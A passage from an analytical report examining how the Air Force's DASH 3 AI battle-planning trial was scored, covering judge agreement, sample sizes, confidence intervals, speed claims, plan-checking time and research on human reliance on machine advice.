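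Researchers often measure agreement between two judges with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement they would reach by luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of plans on which the judges give the same verdict, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned their own number of passes at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

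The two judges above give the same verdict on 48 + 3 = 51 plans, so pₒ is 0.51. By chance they would both pass a plan with probability 0.97 × 0.48 and both fail it with probability 0.03 × 0.52, which makes pₑ about 0.481. Kappa is then (0.51 − 0.481) / (1 − 0.481), or about 0.06. Their verdicts agree barely more often than by chance, although both judges saw the same faults. A written rubric with a stated pass mark would fix this.

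The correction for luck matters most when nearly everything passes, as it did for the best tool. Suppose two judges each pass 97 plans out of 100 and fail 3, but they fail different ones. They agree on 94% of the plans, but the agreement expected by chance is 0.97² + 0.03², or about 94.2%, so kappa is slightly below zero. A statement that the DASH 3 judges usually agreed would therefore mean little without a kappa value.

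Judges could also record each plan's faults and set the pass mark later. Readers could then see how many plans were ready, fixable or beyond repair, and apply a standard that suited their purpose. For example, a commander can accept a fixable plan with ten minutes to spare but not with thirty seconds.

### Whether the judges knew who wrote each plan

The published accounts of DASH 3 do not mention blinding, the practice of hiding from judges who or what produced each plan. Blinding is the usual protection against a judge who wants one side to win.

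Hiding from the judges whether a plan came from a person or a program would have been hard to do well. A program can fill in every field for every aircraft, while a crew with minutes left may write down only the essentials, so a judge could easily tell the two apart. Someone independent would have had to copy both plans into the same template without correcting anything.

The format of a plan can affect how accurately judges read it, as well as how fairly they compare it with others. In an experiment with 24 participants, the Air Force Research Laboratory tested three ways to display tasks that depend on one another, using scenarios from emergency medical services. People answered questions about the dependencies more accurately with a timeline than with a checklist or a combination of the two. Many faults in a battle plan involve dependencies, such as jamming that stops too early. If the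 software drew timelines and the crews handed in notes, the judges may have been better at finding such faults in the software's plans, which would have put the software at a disadvantage. They might equally have taken gaps in the notes for mistakes, which would have put the crews at a disadvantage.

Another of the laboratory's experiments, reported in the same magazine, bears on whether judges should see a tool's argument for its plan. Participants looked at intelligence reports and decided whether an anomaly was serious enough to change the course of action. An AI assistant detected anomalies correctly in about 83% of trials but interpreted them correctly in only 50%. Although the researchers had warned participants that the assistant made mistakes, participants who received wrong advice did much worse than people with no assistant. It made no difference whether they saw the advice throughout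 or only after they had reviewed the material themselves.

These results are initial, and the participants worked under time pressure, which the DASH 3 judges may not have faced. Still, the results suggest that telling judges to think independently is a weak safeguard. Removing the tool's explanations before judging would be safer, at least when the aim is to score the plan itself.

If the crews spoke their plans, transcription errors may also have affected how the plans were judged. The laboratory built a speech recogniser for the sprints that turns operators' communications into text for the software. On recordings from DASH, it got 6.0% of words wrong, compared with 17.5% for the commercial system it replaced. Even at the lower rate, a single wrong callsign or bearing can ruin a plan. The organisers used the recogniser at DASH 2, and the laboratory expected to use it at all later sprints.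 There is no account of judges working from its transcripts, but if they did, they would have needed to check the audio before blaming a crew for an error.

The number of judges matters too. With only one, agreement between judges can't be measured, and that judge's dislike of a tactic could lower the score of every plan that uses it. Three judges could decide by majority vote. Their experience also matters, since an expert on air strikes might know little about protecting a drifting ship.

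### Too many plans to read

Judges may not have been able to mark all the machine plans by hand. At DASH 2, two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems. At two minutes per solution, a judge would need more than 200 hours, or five working weeks, to check one company's output. The Air Force has not said how many plans the DASH 3 tools produced. They may have produced fewer, but a full course of action takes longer to check than a choice of weapon.

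The judges may have read only a sample of the plans, in which case the result depends on how they drew it. Suppose a tool produces 300 plans for a problem and ranks them, and the top ten are all sound but half of the rest are not. A sample of the top ten would give a rate of 100%, and a random sample would give a little over 50%. Both figures would be accurate, but the first is a better guide to what a busy commander would see, and the second to how far anyone can trust the whole list.

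The alternative is to have a program check the plans. It can easily calculate whether a tanker arrives in time, whether a missile has the range, and whether enough missiles are on the way to meet a required probability. It would have more trouble checking whether the tactics are sound, unless somebody had turned them into rules.

Some scoring in the other sprints may have been automatic. Henley reported that one change to an algorithm at DASH 2 would have raised the validity of its recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Calculating that must have required knowing how many recommendations shared the same fault, which is easier to count with a program than by hand. Henley also said that at a later sprint, software from the laboratory assessed the runs in real time and showed developers and operators "process execution metrics" for each trial. That phrase suggests times and counts more than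 tactical merit. Nobody has described such a system at DASH 3.

Automatic checks would make the scoring consistent and blind, but if the checker used the spreadsheets from the briefing pack, the viability rate would mostly measure how consistent the plans were with the pack. A tool that had loaded the spreadsheets correctly would seldom fail, while a crew that misremembered a range would fail often. The published scores fit both automatic checks of this kind and careful marking by experts, so they can't be used to determine which method the Air Force used.

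### How the same laboratory has used expert judges

The 711th has run or sponsored other studies in which experts judged the products of people and machines. The wing's involvement makes these studies useful for comparison, although they did not involve battle plans like those at DASH 3.

In one study, described by the Air Force Research Laboratory, five Air Force Academy cadets tested whether AI helps people invent military technology, such as a system for covert communication without speech. Participants alternated between working alone and in pairs, with and without an AI assistant. Experts then rated each concept separately for originality, effectiveness and ease of implementation. Concepts made with AI tended to be more original but less ready to implement.

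A single verdict of "viable" or "not viable" would have hidden that trade-off. The DASH 3 label may hide a similar one, since it combines at least two qualities. If the Air Force had published separate rates for "viable" and "tactically valid", readers could tell whether the crews' errors were mainly in physics or in tactics.

The laboratory also had experts score AI-controlled enemy aircraft that flew against human pilots in a simulator in September 2024 and April 2025. The average scores were at or above 70%. Unlike a viability rate of 70%, which means that three flights in ten failed, an average score of 70% doesn't show how many failed. Every flight may have been fairly good, or most may have been excellent and a few disastrous.

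The laboratory's short accounts of these two studies leave out how many experts took part and how much they agreed. The lack of such details about DASH 3 may therefore reflect how the Air Force writes up its research for the public more than the trial itself.

A better evaluation method was available. The same magazine describes SimMD, which the contractor Aptima developed with the laboratory's support to evaluate training technology. It combines scores with structured comments from operators, instructors and trainees, and statistically checks whether the raters agree. Aptima's scientists wrote that they had recently used it to evaluate AI in air battle management, but they did not say whether that work was part of a DASH sprint.

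## What the 97% and 48% figures measure

The viability rate is a simple fraction:

viability rate = plans accepted / plans scored

The Air Force has published only the percentages. No public source gives either denominator, so the 97% could mean 29 good plans out of 30 or 2,910 out of 3,000.

It is also unclear whether the judges counted unfinished plans as failures. Suppose the crews started 21 plans, finished 12 before time ran out, and got ten of those right. Their rate would be 83% (10/12) if the judges scored only finished plans, but 48% (10/21) if unfinished plans counted as failures. Henley wrote that 48% of the "options" were acceptable, which sounds like finished plans, but the word is too vague to be sure. The same choice arose in *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), which tested how well language models do mission analysis, the planning step in which a military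 staff defines its problem before proposing courses of action. One model's content filter cut off nearly all its answers in two of the ten scenarios. The researchers graded the incomplete answers as they stood, because they considered such failures a real weakness in a planning system.

The viability rate also depends on how many plans come from each problem. A tool that produced 300 acceptable plans for the airstrike and ten unacceptable ones for the drifting ship would have a viability rate of 300/310, or 97%, even though it failed one of the two problems. Averaging the rates for the two problems would give 50%.

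### The smallest samples that fit

If the two figures are simple proportions rounded to the nearest percent, the 48% for humans requires at least 21 plans and the 97% for the best tool requires at least 29. Ten acceptable human plans out of 21 is 47.6%, whereas with 20 plans the closest possible rates are 45% and 50%. For the tool, one failure in 29 plans gives 96.6%, but one in 28 gives 96.4%, which rounds down to 96%. These minimums would not apply if the Air Force had averaged separate rates for each crew or problem.

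A confidence interval shows how far luck could have moved a result from a small sample. The textbook formula works badly near 100%, and for 28 plans out of 29 it gives an upper limit of 103%. The Wilson interval avoids this. For an observed proportion *p* in a sample of *n*, it is

[*p* + z²/2n ± z√(*p*(1 − *p*)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence.

| | Smallest sample that fits | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
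|---|---|---|---|
| Crews | 10 of 21 | 47.6% | 28–68% |
| Best tool | 28 of 29 | 96.6% | 83–99% |

The intervals do not overlap even at these minimum sample sizes. If the crews and the tool were equally good, a gap this large in the tool's favour would occur less than once in 10,000 trials (by Fisher's exact test, which counts the ways the same passes and failures could be assigned at random). Larger samples would make luck an even less likely explanation. But these calculations assume that the plans are independent, meaning that the result for one plan does not help predict the result for another.

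The Air Force could remove much of the guesswork by publishing the number of graded items behind each percentage. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, recommends that anyone who grades AI work state how many graded items each conclusion rests on. Epstein re-ran the judging of a simulated exercise and traced one published finding to just 15 rulings. How often that finding appeared changed every time an AI judge ruled on the same material again.

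### Why the plans are not independent

Plans for the same problem tend to pass or fail together. A program that has the wrong range for a tanker will make the same mistake in every plan that uses the tanker, and a crew that misremembers a missile's range will repeat that error in much the same way. According to DefenseScoop, a single fix raised the share of valid recommendations from one DASH 2 tool from about 70% to more than 90%, so roughly two-thirds or more of its invalid recommendations had the same cause. Thousands of recommendations that can share a cause of failure are therefore much weaker evidence than thousands of separate tests.

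Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size:

effective sample = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here *n* is the number of plans, *m* is the number of plans per problem, and ρ is the correlation between plans for the same problem, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (all pass or all fail). Suppose crews wrote 40 plans, ten for each of four problems, and ρ is one-third. The effective sample is 40 / (1 + 9 × ⅓) = 10. If 19 of the 40 plans passed, the Wilson interval for the crews' rate widens from 33–63% to about 22–75%.

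In the extreme case, ρ is 1 and four problems give only four results per side. The tool might pass all four and the crews two. With six passes among eight results, luck alone would give the tool a perfect score 21% of the time, which is too often to rule out luck.

Plans made by the same people are also not independent, because they share those people's strengths and gaps. Rotating the operators should keep one weak crew from dominating the result, but if there were only a dozen operators, the human rate would still depend on the skills of those dozen.

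Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues dealt with the problem by treating the scenario as the unit of analysis. They collected at least three answers per scenario from each model and graded each answer against between 74 and 170 requirements. They averaged the scores within each scenario and calculated their intervals from the ten averages. The margin was about 0.08 either way on a scale where a perfect answer scores 1, which was too wide to separate models ranked next to each other. Most of the published scenarios in DASH 3 came from a list of four, so a margin calculated the same way could be wider still.

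The gap between the best tool and the crews is probably real for the problems the Air Force used. Its size on a new set of problems is much less certain, and that uncertainty depends more on the number of problems in the trial than on the number of plans.

### The best of several tools

The 97% is the best tool's score, while the 48% describes human performance as a whole. Comparing the top scorer on one side with the whole group on the other exaggerates the difference, because a top score usually reflects luck as well as skill.

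Suppose that seven tools are equally good. Each has a true rate of 85%, so in the long run 85% of its plans are acceptable, and the judges score 30 plans from each. The tools' scores will still differ by luck. If X is the number of failures for one tool, the expected number for the luckiest of the seven is

P(X ≥ 1)⁷ + P(X ≥ 2)⁷ + P(X ≥ 3)⁷ + … ≈ 0.95 + 0.71 + 0.32 + 0.07 + …

which comes to about 2. The best tool would therefore be expected to get about 28 plans out of 30 right, a score of 93%. There is a 29% chance that at least one tool would score 97% or more. An Air Force that bought the winner would still get a tool with a true rate of 85%.

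The same thing would happen with people. If seven crews each had a true rate of 48% and wrote ten plans, the best crew would score about 69% on average. A fair comparison would compare the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew.

Selection cannot account for the whole gap, though. If all seven tools had a true rate of 48%, the chance that any of them would get 29 of 30 plans right would be less than one in ten million, again assuming independent plans. In the example with a true rate of 85%, a winner that scores 97% is 12 points above its true rate, so the real gap is still 37 points, rather than 49.

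The other tools' scores would help a lot in interpreting this result. If they were all above 90%, luck in picking the winner would matter little, and the Air Force could expect several firms to do the job well. If most were near 48%, the result would apply to only one company, and perhaps reflect how carefully it prepared its data. Breaking Defense reported that "at least one" algorithm made fewer errors than the humans, which is consistent with either possibility.

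The Air Force could also test the winning tool on new problems and publish that score. The tool's luck in the first round would not carry over, so the second score would be a fairer estimate of what a buyer would get.

### People, software and teams

The Air Force Research Laboratory set out to measure the rate for human-machine teams, but the Air Force published rates only for people working alone and for the software's raw output.

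Those two figures don't determine the team's rate. Suppose a tool gives a crew 100 plans, of which 97 are acceptable. The crew repairs two of the three bad plans but spoils five good ones while adjusting them. The team ends up with 94 acceptable plans, fewer than the software produced alone. A more careful crew might repair all three and spoil none, for a rate of 100%. The team's rate depends on how well the crew checks plans, which is a different skill from writing them.

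It also matters whether people and software fail on the same problems, and two overall rates cannot show that. Epstein's experiment shows how a total can hide differences in individual results. In that exercise, a player's action succeeded if a die roll reached a target number. Epstein kept the die rolls fixed and compared a rulebook's targets with those set by a panel of four AI judges. The panel's targets changed the outcome of 40 of 378 actions, but the number of successes changed by only 8, because 24 changes went one way and 16 the other.

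The same could be true of battle plans. If the tool's rare failures were on problems that the crews found easy, the crews and the tool together could do better than either alone. If the tool failed on the same problems as the crews, the crews would be a poor safeguard, since they would be checking plans for problems they did not understand.

The Air Force may have been able to calculate a team rate. Nguyen, the operator who became less sceptical over the sprint, told Henley that the AI gave crews "a solid starting point to build from", so at least some crews built on its plans. The organisers had already tested such teams at DASH 2.

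The Air Force has published one operator's estimate of a team's output from a later trial. Henley (2026) reported in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that Capt. Adam Sochia's team needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, and a week later could finish five or six in that time with a tool's help. This describes people and software working together, but the team had also had a week's practice, and Henley gave only the number of taskings finished, not the share that were acceptable.

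The 97% may not be raw output either. An operator may have reviewed the tool's plans and submitted only the promising ones. The figure would then include some human judgement, and the tool's unfiltered rate would be lower.

### What a pass mark leaves out

The viability rate counts all acceptable plans equally, even if one would destroy the radar with two aircraft and another with eight. Ratings of utility, cost and risk would help a commander choose the better one, but a pass or fail score doesn't include those ratings.

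Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues weighted each requirement by importance: 9 points if missing it would break the analysis, 5 if missing it would materially weaken the analysis, and 2 if it was a useful nuance. They also listed specific mistakes and deducted 5 or 9 points for each one a model made. The score is the points earned minus deductions, divided by the points available.

The table applies their weights to an invented battle plan with five requirements, worth 9, 9, 5, 5 and 2 points, or 30 in total.

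| Fault in the plan | Calculation | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out a spare radio frequency (2 points) | (30 − 2)/30 | 0.93 |
| Leaves out the tanker (9 points) | (30 − 9)/30 | 0.70 |
| Includes everything, but sends the tanker past a missile battery (9-point deduction) | (30 − 9)/30 | 0.70 |
| Leaves out the jamming aircraft (9 points) and sends the tanker past the battery (9-point deduction) | (30 − 18)/30 | 0.40 |

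A judge who rejects any plan with a fault would reject all four. A more lenient judge might accept the first and reject the rest, but would still give the third and fourth the same result.

How much the tool's 3% failure rate matters depends partly on how easy its bad plans are to spot. A crew that runs out of time may hand in a plan so obviously incomplete that nobody would launch it, while a program may produce one that looks complete but has a fatal error in the fuel calculation. Breaking Defense pointed out in its report on DASH 2 that subtle errors are harder to catch and take more expertise to correct. Three convincing bad plans in 100 could do more damage than 52 visibly unfinished ones. There is no public account of what either side's rejected plans at DASH 3 looked like.

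The rate also doesn't count good options that a tool missed, and a system that makes few mistakes can still miss a lot. In the mission-analysis tests by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the fewest mistakes but ranked only fifth for covering what a planning staff would need.

The best model in those tests satisfied 62% of the grading items, but that figure is not comparable to the 97% viability rate. The researchers gave general-purpose models a packet of documents in a single prompt, while the DASH 3 companies built tools for one task and could prepare the data. The 62% is also a share of individual items, while a viability rate is a share of whole plans. Every model's answers contained on average three to five of the listed wrong moves, so very few would have passed if one wrong move failed the whole answer.

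### An opponent who responds

A plan can also look sound and fail because the enemy reacts to it. Suppose a bomber can approach from the north or the south, and the enemy has one mobile missile battery. The strike succeeds 90% of the time on the undefended route and 30% on the defended one. A judge who looks at a single plan before the battery has moved might accept either route.

If a tool always chooses the north, the enemy will eventually put the battery there, and the success rate will fall to 30%. If the tool chooses at random with equal chances, the enemy can do no better than guess, and the success rate is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30%, or 60%. Both tools could have a viability rate of 100%, but the random one would succeed twice as often against an enemy who learns.

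To measure this, the organisers would need to play out each plan, preferably many times, against people or software trying to defeat it. The public accounts of DASH 3 do not describe such a test. The organisers have since moved in this direction. After a later sprint, Ohlund told Henley that the experiment had focused on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and on problems with no perfect answer. A pass mark is least useful for these problems, because the judges may have to compare several defensible plans with no clear line between right and wrong.

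### How an "80% solution" fits with a 97% rate

Nguyen's remark about "80% solutions" is consistent with the 97% viability rate. Nguyen was grading how complete or good a plan was, while the viability rate is the share of plans that were good enough.

Suppose a judge scores each of 100 plans out of 100 points and accepts any plan that scores at least 70. If 97 plans score 80 and three score 20, the viability rate is 97%, even though no plan scores above 80 and the average score is 78.2. Nguyen and Ohlund could both be right about this set of plans.

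They may also have been talking about different tools. Nguyen said "some" of the outputs and did not name a team, whereas the 97% figure is for one company's tool. An operator who worked with several tools, or with an early version of the best one, could easily have seen worse plans than those counted in the final score.

The missing 20% might be a radio frequency that a crew could add in seconds, or it might be the suppression of an air-defence site, which could mean finding more aircraft and changing the timing of everything else. To a team, the time and skill needed to finish the plan matter as much as its score. Nguyen found the outputs useful as a foundation, which suggests the repairs were manageable, but this is one operator's impression of some of the plans.

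### The report of no hallucinations

Taken literally, Henley's definition of hallucinations as "incorrect or irrelevant outputs" would cover most bad plans. The best tool's rate was 97%, so about 3% of its plans were unacceptable, and presumably some of those were incorrect. Ohlund said the team had not observed any hallucinations, but must have meant something narrower, probably invented details such as an aircraft or airfield that was not in the scenario.

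Others use "hallucination" more broadly. The War Zone put "hallucinations" in its headline about DASH 2, where the example was a plan that proposed the infrared weapon without accounting for cloud. Nothing in that plan was made up, so the same error at DASH 3 might have lowered a tool's viability rate without counting as a hallucination.

Collins later wrote that Ohlund's team had seen no hallucinations "during the experiments", in the plural. Ohlund's published remark was about DASH 3 alone.

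Henley did not report how many outputs the organisers checked or what they looked for. A small check can easily miss a rare fault. If a fraction *p* of outputs contain a hallucination, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent outputs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper limit on the rate of about 3/*n*. Finding no hallucinations in 100 plans is therefore consistent with a rate of up to about 3%, and finding none in 1,000 with a rate of up to about 0.3%. These limits assume that the person checking would recognise every hallucination, which is hard when the scenario is full of unfamiliar stand-in data.

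The design of the tools may explain the clean result. A program that can only pick aircraft from a fixed list cannot invent one. Telling a language model to work from data that people have checked is a well-known way to reduce hallucinations, as Breaking Defense noted, and the briefing pack could have served as that data. Ohlund warned that language models without training in military jargon remained a risk. Outsiders don't know which tools used language models, so they cannot tell whether the companies had solved the difficult problem of hallucination or mostly avoided it.

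A plan can also fail because of something it leaves out. A strike plan might list real aircraft with correct speeds and ranges but omit the tanker they need for the flight home. Every statement in it would be true, but the aircraft would run out of fuel. A judge could catch this by tracing the fuel, but not by checking for invented facts.

Omissions seem to be very common in AI planning. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues sorted 31,882 unmet requirements by the reason their AI grader gave for each. About 60% were outright omissions, 8% were incomplete treatments, and only 1.6% were incorrect or unsupported content. The sorting was rough because it relied on keywords, and it left 28% of the failures without a category. It also excluded the wrong moves that the researchers had listed separately, and the task was an earlier planning step than the one in DASH 3. Still, if battle plans fail in a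 similar way, an operator checking one should spend more time looking for omissions, such as a missing tanker, than for incorrect or unsupported content.

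## What the "up to 90% faster" figure measures

If "90% faster" means that the software needed 90% less time, the Air Force's speed figures are inconsistent. Crews typically took around 19 minutes (1,140 seconds), so a 90% cut would leave 114 seconds, or nearly two minutes. But Ohlund also said the software generated plans in under one minute, a cut of at least 94.7% (1 − 60/1,140), which is more than the maximum implied by "up to 90%".

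Henley also wrote of "tens of seconds", which could mean an even larger reduction in time. Taking 20 seconds would be a 98% reduction, and taking about 34 seconds would be a 97% reduction. A reader could easily mistake the 97% viability rate for a speed result because it roughly matches these figures.

The published figures do not reduce to one calculation. There are several possible reasons, none of which the Air Force has confirmed:

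- **Different baselines.** The "traditional methods" behind the 90% may not be the crews who took 19 minutes. Henley wrote that manual planning once took "minutes or tens of minutes", and a 90% cut from ten minutes is exactly one minute.
- **Different tools.** The 90% could describe the tool with the best viability rate, and the time of under one minute a quicker but less reliable one.
- **Different problems.** Software might need 20 seconds for an airstrike and two minutes for the drifting ship.
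- **Different stretches of work.** The 90% might include time for an operator to enter the problem or read the answer.
- **Different averages.** Suppose a crew takes 4 minutes on an easy problem and 34 on a hard one, an average of 19, while a tool takes 2 minutes and 1 minute. The tool saves 50% on the first and 97% on the second, an average of about 74%. But it saves 92% of the total time.

The choice of average can change the result in real data too. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reanalysed a study by the AI evaluator METR in which experienced software developers worked more slowly with AI tools. The same 246 tasks show a slowdown of 19% or 24%, depending on the calculation.

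### What "faster" and "up to" could mean

"90% faster" can also mean a 90% higher rate of work. A crew working at 1.9 times its old rate would need ten minutes for a job that used to take 19. If the crew took 90% less time, it would be working at ten times its old rate. The Air Force probably meant less time, since ten minutes is much longer than "under one minute". But ten minutes would be believable for a whole job in which people read and correct the software's plans.

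The "up to 90% faster" figure is a maximum, so it would still be true if one tool was 90% faster on one problem and the others were 40% faster. It also seems to compare the software's best result with a typical human time. No public source gives the fastest crew's time or the typical tool's time.

It is also unclear whether the 19 minutes covers one plan or several. Henley used the plural, "courses of action", for both sides. Breaking Defense reported that crews at DASH 2 made three plans in about 16 minutes, so the DASH 3 figure could cover several as well. The published times are consistent with a tool working at about six times the crew's rate, if the crew made three plans in 19 minutes and the tool made one in a minute, or at 190 times, if the crew made one and the tool made ten.

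### Where the clock starts and stops

A planning job has several stages, and the accounts of DASH 3 give times for only one of them.

| Stage | What the public accounts describe | Inside the published times? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the briefing | About 20 pages, which both sides received beforehand | Probably not |
| Preparing the data | Extensive work by the company with the best tool | Probably not |
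| Entering the problem | Nothing | Unclear |
| Generating plans | About 19 minutes for crews, under one minute for software | Yes |
| Human checking | Organisers monitored outputs, but no account gives a time | Unclear |
| Approval | Humans keep the final decision, but no account gives a time | Probably not |

The time pressure that Ohlund described to Breaking Defense suggests that the crews were timed from receiving a problem to handing in an answer. That time would include some checking, because people who work out a tanker's route also think about its fuel. The minute counted for the software may have ended when it produced a plan, before anyone had read it.

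Entering the problem may have taken little time. Senior Airman Besner Carranza told DefenseScoop that at DASH 2, a tasking order appeared in the operators' system and the software copied it. But if someone at DASH 3 had to turn a written problem into fields on a form, that could have taken longer than generating the plan.

Data preparation is harder to compare because it happens once and then serves many plans. If it takes an engineer eight hours and the tool then saves 18 minutes per plan, the time saved exceeds the preparation time after 27 plans. An Air Force at war would accept much more preparation for the same savings, since an hour of an engineer's time the day before matters far less than a minute during an attack.

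The stopping point greatly affected the speedup in OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), which compared AI models with industry experts on real work tasks. OpenAI announced that models could finish these tasks roughly 100 times faster than the experts. When an expert reviewed every output and redid the failures, GPT-5 made the job only 1.12 to 1.39 times as fast. Lijo calculated that review time alone would cap the gain at 3.6 times, even if every output were right. Review time also limits the gain for battle plans, although a fixed format might make them quicker to read than a long office document.

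### How checking limits the number of usable plans

If the 19 minutes is for one plan, a crew writes about 3.2 plans an hour, and at a 48% viability rate about 1.5 of those are viable. A tool that generates one plan a minute produces 60 an hour, and at a 97% rate about 58 are viable, or 38 times as many.

That advantage shrinks once somebody has to check the machine plans. This table assumes that one person checks them while the tool keeps generating more. The checking times are also assumptions, because the Air Force has not published any for DASH 3.

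| Assumed time to check a plan | Machine plans checked per hour | Acceptable plans among them | Compared with the crew's 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 60 | 58 | 38 times |
| 2 minutes | 30 | 29 | 19 times |
| 5 minutes | 12 | 11.6 | 8 times |
| 10 minutes | 6 | 5.8 | 4 times |

At two minutes each, the checker gets through 30 plans in an hour and leaves the other 30 unchecked. Making the tool ten times faster would only add to the unchecked plans, while halving the checking time would double the number of plans ready for use. The table favors the crew because it includes no check of their plans. It also favors the tool, because 29 acceptable plans for one problem are much less useful than one plan for each of 29 problems.

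The table also assumes that a check finds every fault, which a quick one will not. Lijo treats checking as a search. If a draft contains a fault, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ is the average time it takes to find a fault that is there. If κ is five minutes, Lijo's illustrative value, a two-minute check finds only 33% of faults. Thirty plans at a viability rate of 97% contain about 0.9 bad ones on average, so roughly 0.6 an hour would get past the checker. Finding 95% of the faults would take 15 minutes per plan.

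How long to check depends on what a missed fault costs. In Lijo's model, the checking time that minimises the total cost is

V* = κ ln[q(c − R)/κ]

when that is above zero. Here *q* is the chance that a plan is faulty, *R* is the time to repair a fault the checker finds, and *c* is the cost of a missed one, all in minutes where they are times or costs. Take a *q* of 3%, a κ of five minutes and an *R* of ten. If a missed fault costs ten hours of later work, the best checking time is about 6 minutes. If it costs 100 hours, it is about 18 minutes, almost as long as a crew takes to write a plan.

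Hours of work are a poor way to measure the loss of an aircraft, and nobody has published a value of κ for battle plans. Still, the calculation shows why a tool that makes few errors may need long checks when those errors are serious. It leaves out deadlines, however, and in a battle even a perfect check may finish too late to be useful.

### When speed matters

Speed matters most when a plan has a deadline. If a mobile missile launcher will move in 15 minutes, a crew that needs 19 minutes to plan will miss it, however good the plan is. With a tool that takes one minute, the crew has up to 14 minutes left to check the plan, get it approved and carry out the strike. Cutting the tool's time from 60 seconds to 6 would add only 54 seconds to that.

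A backlog creates the same pressure. If a new problem arrives every ten minutes and each takes a crew 19 minutes, the crew falls behind by about three problems in the first hour. With a tool that takes one minute, plus five for checking, the crew can keep up. Once it can keep up, extra speed mostly gives the operator more time between problems, which is useful for checking unless commanders fill it with more taskings.

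Some information is useful almost immediately. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Lt. Col. Patricia Brennan reported that the head of Air Force Special Operations Command credited AI with getting threat intelligence to cockpits in two or three seconds during the 2026 war, down from 20 or 30 minutes. A strike plan deserves a much longer check than a threat warning because a commander who approves a faulty plan may lose the aircraft, while a pilot who turns away from a missile that isn't there has usually lost only some time and fuel.

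### How people check machine advice under pressure

Recent experiments suggest that hurried people rely more on machine advice, and usually benefit when the advice is good. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 people whether 78 pairs of photographs showed the same person. The pictures disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants gave an answer, saw a simulated face-recognition system's answer, and could then change their own. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

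The system's advice raised people's accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, with a bigger gain at two seconds than at ten. But people with the system still did worse than the system alone, because they overruled it when it was right and often followed it when it was wrong. Time pressure did not significantly increase their acceptance of its errors, but the test was weak because the system made only two errors at each speed. If battle managers behave the same way, a crew using a tool that scores 97% on its own could score lower than that.

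The fall was much steeper in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026), an experiment on instant AI guidance. Individuals were right 87.1% of the time when the guidance was correct, but only 50.2% of the time when it was deceptive and the workload was high. Simulated groups of eight reached 99.0% with correct guidance but only about 74% with deceptive guidance. Adding more checkers may therefore do little if they all see the same wrong suggestion before thinking about the problem.

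Military training seems to offer some protection against wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier trials with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9%. In the trials with wrong advice, the adjusted rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

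Kahn and colleagues also reported that both groups rejected correct advice in about 44% to 45% of trials. That probably overstates their distrust. The calculation uses 516 cadet trials, which is about the total number of easier trials with AI advice (236 × 5 × 0.44 ≈ 519), so it appears to include cadets who kept their first answer because it already matched the advice.

Better evidence of distrust comes from "Black Box Warfare", a study that Schneier (2026) highlighted in *AI for Military Support*. In two experiments, 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting aid. The abstract reports strong aversion to the algorithm, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage, rather than the over-reliance that many people fear. Excessive distrust would also reduce the speed advantage at DASH 3, because crews would spend time redoing sound plans.

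Explanations reduced that aversion in the Israeli study, but they can also make people too accepting. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged AI answers, 70% of which were correct. Participants given either of two support tools worked faster than those who had only the full source document. Those whose tool used a language model also accepted more answers and trusted the AI more. The DASH 2 software often gave reasons for its rankings, and DefenseScoop reported that this made battle managers more confident. A written justification might shorten a two-minute check to 30 seconds, but that helps little if the operator checks the justification instead of the plan.

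Experience helps people resist wrong AI suggestions, but an older experiment on radiologists suggests that it is not enough. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced. Henley reported that operators at DASH 3 also came to trust the tools more as the sprint went on.

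A tool's published success rate could also discourage checking. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer that checked AI-written briefs against company filings. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafting model's error rate was a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. People may not react as strongly as that model did. But the tool's true success rate may be lower than 97% on problems unlike those in Las Vegas, and an operator who relies on the 97% for such a problem could easily check too little.

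## Whether the other Air Force sprints found the same

The other sprints produced speed gains about as large as DASH 3's, but the Air Force has not reported a comparable quality gap for any of them. Officials said the software at DASH 1 and DASH 2 made errors at about the same rate as people.

### September 2024: the same task

The closest match to DASH 3 is the sprint of 9 to 13 September 2024, which tested the same decision, Generate Battle COAs. Eight companies and a military team from the 805th spent the first three days refining their software.

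Col. Christopher Cannon, who led the ABMS team at the time, told JBSA News that an initial analysis showed the results "certainly exceeded human ability", but he said the team's data was not yet good enough to support final conclusions. The Air Force does not appear to have published the full results.

It is also unclear in what way the software did better. Cannon had just been explaining completeness, so the remark may have meant that the software covered more of the available options. Computers are good at that, but covering more options would not show that a larger share of the software's plans would have worked.

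Cannon seemed most pleased that some teams had built software "that made the decision for the human" by the end of the week. The sprint was partly a test of whether anyone could build such a tool, and a team could pass that test even if its program was often wrong.

### DASH 1: more answers, similar errors

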